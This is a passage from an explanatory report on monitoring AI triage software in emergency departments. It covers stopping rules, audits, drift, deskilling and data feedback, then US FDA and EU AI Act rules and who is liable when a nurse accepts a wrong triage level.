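The second bracket adds the variances of the two rates, 0.25 for the 50% rate and 0.24 for the 40% rate. If a fifth of arrivals are level 2, reviewers would have to read about 1,920 random visits per group, and somewhat more because decisions by the same nurse resemble one another. A department with 200 visits a day has that many visits in about 10 days. But the comparison has to last for months because of the nurses' habits, so reviewers should spread their reviews over the whole period.

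### A stopping rule and its false alarms

Before the launch, the department should write down when it will switch the software off, who can do so at any hour, and who decides whether to restart it. Some events justify stopping at once, such as a suggestion based on another patient's data or a screen that prevents a nurse from entering level 1. For harm that also occurs without the software, the department should set a numerical limit beyond which it will switch the software off.

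Suppose the department counts patients who are assigned level 3, 4 or 5 and then need lifesaving treatment within an hour of arrival. Before the launch there were two a week on average, a baseline invented for this example. If such events are independent, the probability of exactly *k* in a week with an average of *m* is

P(*k*) = e^(−*m*) × *m*^*k* ÷ *k*!

With an average of two a week, the chance of five or more in one week is 5.3%. Because the department checks every week, the chance that at least one week in 12 reaches five is 1 − 0.947¹², or about 48%. A department with this rule would have nearly an even chance of stopping software that had changed nothing within those 12 weeks.

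| Stop if one week has | False alarm within 12 weeks | Chance of detecting a doubled rate within 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or more events | 48% | 84% |
| 6 or more events | 18% | 62% |
| 7 or more events | 5% | 37% |

A higher limit causes fewer false alarms but misses more real harm. The department can partly avoid this tradeoff by using two limits. Five events in a week would lead to a review of every case within a day, and seven would stop the software until the review was finished. The review might show that the nurses had overridden correct suggestions, or that three of the patients had arrived during an outage.

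Adding up four weeks of counts also helps. The expected total is eight, and the chance of 15 or more is 1.7% if the rate has not changed and 63% if it has doubled. The weekly limit of six detects a doubling about as often but has a 6.5% chance of a false alarm over the same four weeks. Because the four-week total takes longer to collect, it should supplement the weekly limits, not replace them.

The baseline count of missed patients has to come from the same kind of search as the later counts. If staff start looking for missed patients only after the launch, they will find more of them, and people may wrongly blame the software for the increase. A month below the limits is weak evidence of safety, since even a doubled rate of missed patients often stays below them.

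### What an agreement rate can hide

After the launch, the easiest figure to monitor is how often nurses accept the suggested level. It is also easy to misread, because good software and inattentive checking both produce a high rate. In these two invented departments, nurses accept about 95% of suggestions:

| | Department A | Department B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions | 5% | 25% |
| Wrong suggestions that nurses correct | 60% | 14% |
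| Correct suggestions that nurses override | 2% | 2% |
| Suggestions accepted | 95% | 95% |
| Final levels that are correct | 96% | 77% |

Only a review of accepted suggestions can tell these departments apart, because both make few wrongful overrides.

A department with 200 visits a day has about 6,000 a month. If nurses accept 90% of the suggestions, reviewers could read a random 100 of the 5,400 accepted ones and 50 of the 600 overrides, without knowing which are which. If three reviewers each spend two minutes on every record, the review takes 15 hours a month in total. If 10 of the 100 accepted levels are wrong, nurses are probably accepting a wrong level for about 540 patients a month. The true error rate among accepted suggestions could be from about 5% to 18%, so the department should combine several months of reviews before concluding that triage has improved or worsened.

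For part of the audit, the department could use the method planned by Sibilio and colleagues. In their study, trained experts will watch routine triage in seven Swiss departments and record the correct level and the reason for any error. Each expert must have at least five years of triage experience and must first practice on shared cases. Nurses may be more careful while someone is watching, but an observer can notice labored breathing that nobody recorded in the chart. An observer who sees a dangerous error should record it and then speak up.

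The time nurses take to accept a suggestion after it appears can help identify where to investigate. If they accept suggestions in under a second on busy evenings, they probably aren't checking them, unless they had already chosen the same level.

Audits are more useful when nurses are told the results. Sax and colleagues cite studies in which audits, continuous monitoring and feedback to clinicians improved triage and maintained the improvement.

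### Updates and drift

A change to the triage software, the electronic record or a vital-signs monitor can alter the suggestions without anyone at the desk noticing. The department should keep a fixed set of perhaps 200 past visits, including rare emergencies, and run them through the software after every update. If any suggested level changes, someone should find out why before nurses rely on the new version. After a major update, the department should also run another silent test.

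The department can't use the fixed set to detect a fault in the live data or a change in the patients. Vasey and colleagues warn that even small differences between the data used to train software and the data it later receives can significantly change its performance. The department should also track missing inputs and the share of patients at each suggested level.

For example, the software might normally suggest level 2 for 25% of 1,400 weekly visits. Chance alone would usually keep the figure between about 23% and 27%, so a rise to 31% needs an explanation. If nurses also chose level 2 more often in their provisional ratings, sicker patients may be arriving, perhaps because of influenza. If only the suggestions changed, a fault in the software or its data is more likely.

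### Working without the software

When the software fails, nurses have to triage without it. Wang and Baiocchi define a "skilling effect" as the difference in performance between people who have just lost the software after using it and people who never had it. In the earlier example, nurses who had never used the software were right about 60% of patients. If experienced users were right about 57% after losing it, the skilling effect would be −3 percentage points. Evidence that AI erodes skills is still limited, and the effect could be positive if nurses learn from good suggestions.

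Each time a department repeats the simulation, it can measure this by comparing nurses' results on the cases without suggestions with the results from before the launch. It can also schedule occasional shifts without the software, with enough staff to cope if triage slows down. These shifts would give nurses practice using the ESI alone and show whether they know how to record a level when the usual screen is unavailable.

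Nurses also need to know when the software has stopped working. With KATE, an outage looks the same as agreement with the nurse's triage level. The screen should show a clear warning whenever the software is not checking levels.

### Levels that the software has already influenced

Once nurses have seen the software's suggestions, the levels they record are no longer independent of it. If the software wrongly suggests level 3 for a high-risk patient and the nurse accepts, the record shows level 3. Anyone who later checks the software against the record will count that suggestion as correct, and a new version trained on the record will learn to repeat the error.

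Suppose the software suggests level 3 for 100 patients who are actually level 2. Before the launch, nurses might have assigned level 2 to 50 of them. If nurses assign level 2 to only 30 after the launch, the software's apparent accuracy for these patients, when judged against the nurses' levels, rises from at most 50% to as much as 70%, although every suggestion is still wrong. The training data for the next version also contain up to 20 more wrong examples.

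Retraining on outcomes can cause the opposite problem. If a correct suggestion of level 2 leads to prompt treatment and a good outcome, the new version may learn to rate such patients as less urgent.

To limit the problem, the department should store the nurse's provisional level separately from the final one, along with the suggestion, the software version and whether the nurse saw the suggestion. Levels from blinded reviewers and from blocks without the software are better for testing or retraining than the final levels in the record. Even these aren't completely independent of the software, because a nurse who has used it for a year may have learned to choose the levels it would suggest, and its alerts may have prompted notes that reviewers read. The department should therefore keep a set of reviewed visits from before the launch, although these become less representative as patients and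 treatments change.

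## Legal requirements and who answers for the final level

Even after thorough testing, a hospital may not know whether its triage software needed regulatory clearance or who will be legally responsible if a nurse accepts a wrong level. As of December 2026, the software's regulatory status is debatable under US rules. The European Union has adopted detailed requirements for such software, but most do not apply yet.

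### The American test

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. In 2016 Congress exempted software that helps clinicians make decisions if it meets four criteria. The FDA's current nonbinding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how the agency interprets these legal criteria.

The guidance's examples don't include software that suggests an ESI level, so the right-hand column below applies the agency's reasoning to that case and is not an agency ruling.

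| To be exempt, the software must | Applied to a suggested ESI level |
|---|---|
| 1. Not analyze medical images, or signals or patterns from monitoring equipment | One routine set of vital signs is generally acceptable, but a continuous feed from a monitor is not |
| 2. Work from medical information, such as symptoms or test results | Age, main complaint and medical history should qualify |
| 3. Support a clinician's judgment without directing or replacing it | A single suggested level may count as too specific |
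| 4. Let the clinician review the basis of the recommendation independently | The software fails if the decision is time-critical |

Despite the third criterion, FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. A manufacturer could argue that triage fits this description because every patient gets exactly one level.

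Software that fails the fourth criterion does not get that leniency, so the status of triage software depends largely on whether triage is time-critical. The agency reasons that a clinician making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation, and that automation bias increases when time is short. In the 2022 version of the guidance, urgency counted against software under the third criterion. The law firm Covington points out in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that moving urgency to the fourth criterion did not change the overall approach, and that the agency still has not defined "time critical".

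In the examples, software that recommends a care pathway for chronic back pain can qualify for the leniency, but the same software for acute back pain after an injury is a regulated device. An algorithm that indicates whether to transfer a stroke patient to a major center is also regulated. However, officials said at a March town hall, transcribed in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), that use in acute care does not by itself make software a device, and that software can sometimes pass even if it warns of harm within 24 hours.

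The more natural reading is that software suggesting triage levels supports time-critical decisions and is therefore a device, although the FDA has not said so. A manufacturer could argue that a nurse has time to think about most suggestions, and that choosing between levels 4 and 5 is never urgent. But the same software also suggests level 2, and its main selling point is that it finds high-risk patients whom a nurse would have left in the waiting room. The nurse has a few minutes to decide about them. If the software is a device, device rules apply, which can include FDA review before sale, but that would not make it illegal to use.

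### Reviewing the basis of a suggestion

Even without time pressure, software fails the fourth criterion if the clinician cannot see what a recommendation rests on. The agency recommends that manufacturers provide, in plain language:

- the intended users and patients
- the inputs the software needs and how staff should obtain them
- how the developers built and tested it, on which patients, and with what results
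- what is known and unknown about the individual patient, including missing or corrupted inputs

These recommendations apply whether or not the software is proprietary. In one example, reproduced in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram is a device, even though the decision is not urgent, because its manufacturer does not adequately disclose the inputs, describe how the training and test data differ, or show which variables influenced each recommendation.

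TriageGO shows the main reasons for each suggestion, which addresses the last of these points, but its manufacturer keeps the thresholds secret. It is debatable whether a nurse can independently review a level without knowing the threshold that produced it. The officials at the town hall said language models can also qualify if they sufficiently enable independent review. A fluent explanation alone would be weak evidence that a model does so.

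A hospital can ask for everything on the list regardless of the product's legal status. The last item is especially useful at a triage desk, because a nurse who sees "no medication list found" knows to ask the patient about their medications.

### The published status of KATE and TriageGO

In November 2023, Mednition announced in *FDA Grants KATE AI Breakthrough Device Designation for Early Sepsis Detection* that KATE Sepsis had received a designation meant to speed up FDA review. The designation is not a clearance or an approval, and it covers only the sepsis function. A hospital should not accept it as evidence that the FDA has reviewed KATE's ESI suggestions.

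The agency assesses each function of a product separately, so the two functions can have different legal statuses. One of the guidance's examples of a device is software that analyzes patient information to detect a life-threatening condition, such as sepsis, and alerts a clinician. The sepsis alert closely resembles this example, but the ESI suggestion has no such close match.

Beckman Coulter's product page, *How Does TriageGO Work?*, and a news release from its sister company Radiometer, *Study finds that new AI-enabled tool, TriageGO, is associated with improved triage* (2025), both state that TriageGO is available only in the United States. Neither mentions an FDA clearance or a device class, but this omission does not establish that TriageGO is exempt or that it lacks a clearance it needs.

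A buyer can settle much of this by asking each vendor in writing whether it considers the function that suggests a triage level to be a medical device. If so, the vendor should supply the clearance number or explain why the function doesn't need clearance. If not, it should explain how the function meets the fourth criterion, including why the decision is not time-critical. The answer also matters later, because a company that has told the FDA's lawyers that nurses have time to review each suggestion would have difficulty telling a hospital that the tool works without that time.

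### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists them, and point 5(d) includes "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" alongside software that prioritizes emergency calls. Lawmakers explained that such systems make decisions in situations critical to people's life and health.

The Act exempts some listed systems from the high-risk rules if they pose no significant risk, such as those that only improve the result of a task a person has already completed. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, and in EU law profiling includes using personal data to predict someone's health. A triage tool would therefore be very unlikely to qualify, even one like KATE, which responds after the nurse has chosen a level.

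Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider, usually the manufacturer, to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, and disregard or override it. The provider must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness is a modest safeguard, since trained physicians still followed errors planted in AI output.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The hospital must also tell staff before it introduces the system, and tell patients that the system is helping to make decisions about them. A setting that stops a nurse from choosing a level more than one step from the AI's suggestion would be hard to reconcile with the duty to give that nurse authority. The Act does not specify how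 many minutes an overseer needs. A nurse could argue that "necessary support" includes enough colleagues on the shift to make checking possible, but no court has decided this.

A hospital that trains a model on its own records and puts it into service under its own name becomes the provider and has to meet both sets of duties. A hospital could do this with the small Qwen model tested on children's visits. A hospital that adapts a general-purpose chatbot for triage also becomes the provider, with the same duties.

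### When the European duties apply

These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them a few days before that date. The amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
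|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems listed in Annex III | December 2, 2027 |
| Systems embedded in products under EU safety law listed in Annex I, section A | August 2, 2028 |

Triage software can belong in both rows because Annex III lists it by name and it may also be a medical device. Preparing for the earlier date is safer unless the manufacturer can justify the later one in writing. Systems on the market before the deadline have a grace period that can last until their design changes significantly, so a major update could bring an old product under the new rules.

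Another amendment extends the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This may help hospitals check for unequal triage, but a European hospital that wants to compare undertriage by ethnicity should still ask its data protection officer first.

European medical-device law already applies. Under the Medical Device Regulation, software is a device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis, prediction or treatment. Software that informs diagnostic or treatment decisions is at least class IIa, and the class rises if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration or death. An independent body must assess any product in class IIa or higher before it goes on sale.

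The same software can thus be unregulated in one market and a medical device in another. Infermedica, which makes the tool in the Turkish study, states that its products need no FDA clearance for now but are medical devices in the EU, because the information they collect can contribute to diagnosis or patient management. An American hospital's use of a product therefore doesn't show whether a European hospital may use it.

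### What manufacturers and professional bodies expect of the nurse

Radiometer states in its release that the qualified professional examining the patient is responsible for the final level and must use clinical judgment "as the primary factor in decision-making". In a white paper hosted by HIMSS (2024), a health technology association, Beckman Coulter collects similar statements for seven devices that the FDA has authorized for other purposes, and concludes that the clinician is responsible for the decision.

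Such statements describe how the manufacturer intends people to use the product, which matters to regulators. Who pays compensation when a patient is harmed depends instead on negligence and product liability law, the contract between the hospital and the vendor, and what each of them did.

Professional bodies also want clinicians to keep control, but they differ on what that implies. The American Nurses Association holds that technology supplements a nurse's knowledge and skill, and that nurses remain accountable for their practice even when a system fails. The Emergency Nurses Association likewise says a trained triage nurse should assign the level. It and the American College of Emergency Physicians have endorsed five-level scales such as the ESI, but that endorsement predates today's AI tools and includes no rule for when a clinician disagrees with the software.

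National Nurses United, a large American union, asks for more protection, including a right for nurses to exercise their professional judgment when employers introduce AI. The American Medical Association goes furthest on liability, with a policy that an organization should be liable if it requires clinicians to use AI in a way that prevents them from limiting the harm. The groups want lawmakers and employers to adopt these positions, but courts do not have to follow them.

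### Liability without time or authority

Nurses object that this arrangement makes them answer for software they did not choose and cannot properly check. They may have less than three minutes with a patient, and they may have no clear rule on when they are allowed to change a level, as some nurses interviewed in Shanghai reported.

The FDA's reasoning supports part of this objection. If a clinician under time pressure is unlikely to be able to review a recommendation, a nurse's signature on the final level is weak evidence that anyone reviewed the AI's suggestion.

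Hospitals and manufacturers can reasonably reply that nurses were responsible for triage levels long before the software arrived, and made many errors without it. Only the nurse can see the patient, and a manufacturer cannot know that someone entered the wrong heart rate or failed to mention that the patient was confused. Hospitals also have some reason to restrict overrides, because the nurses who agreed least with TriageGO performed poorly.

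The reply is convincing only if the hospital gives the nurse both the time and the power to disagree. Suppose the software suggests level 4 for a 60-year-old woman who says she has indigestion. The nurse suspects a heart attack and wants level 2, but the system allows a change of only one level, so the nurse enters 3, and the woman collapses in the waiting room.

The nurse still had options, such as taking the patient straight to a treatment room or calling a physician, and a court could ask why the nurse used neither. But it would be unreasonable to examine only the nurse's decision, because the hospital chose the restriction, and the vendor supplied software that permits it while telling nurses to put their own judgment first.

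### What the courts have not settled

In the United States, state law governs most claims of this kind. A court generally asks whether the nurse acted as a reasonably careful nurse would have done in the circumstances. An employer usually has to answer for negligence by its employees at work, and a patient may also sue the hospital for its own failures, such as poor training or unsafe staffing. How these familiar rules apply to a suggested triage level is much less certain. Open questions include:

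- whether accepting a wrong suggestion is a reasonable mistake, and whether overriding a correct one counts against the nurse
- how much of the blame passes to a hospital that gives nurses too little time to check
- whether triage software is a "product" under each state's liability law, and whether a nurse's chance to reject a suggestion protects its maker
- whether FDA clearance, or an exemption from it, helps the manufacturer's defense

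The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. A patient will have to prove that the software was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The manufacturer cannot use a contract term to exclude its liability to the patient. Courts still have to decide when a triage suggestion is wrong enough to make the software defective, since even good software will make some errors.

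A hospital can give nurses authority through its own policy, without waiting for the courts. The policy can state that the triage nurse may enter any level immediately, without a supervisor's approval, and that the hospital will not discipline anyone for a reasoned override that turns out to be wrong. It should also protect a nurse who accepted a wrong suggestion after a proper check, or nurses will learn that wrongly overriding a suggestion is safer for them than wrongly accepting one. Such a policy cannot bind a court or a licensing board, so nurses should also find out whether the hospital's insurance covers them personally.

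The hospital's contract with the vendor should state who pays for harm caused by a software fault, require the vendor to report known errors promptly, and guarantee the hospital access to the stored suggestions, inputs and version numbers. Without those records, the nurse and the hospital may be unable to show what was on the screen when the nurse chose the level.
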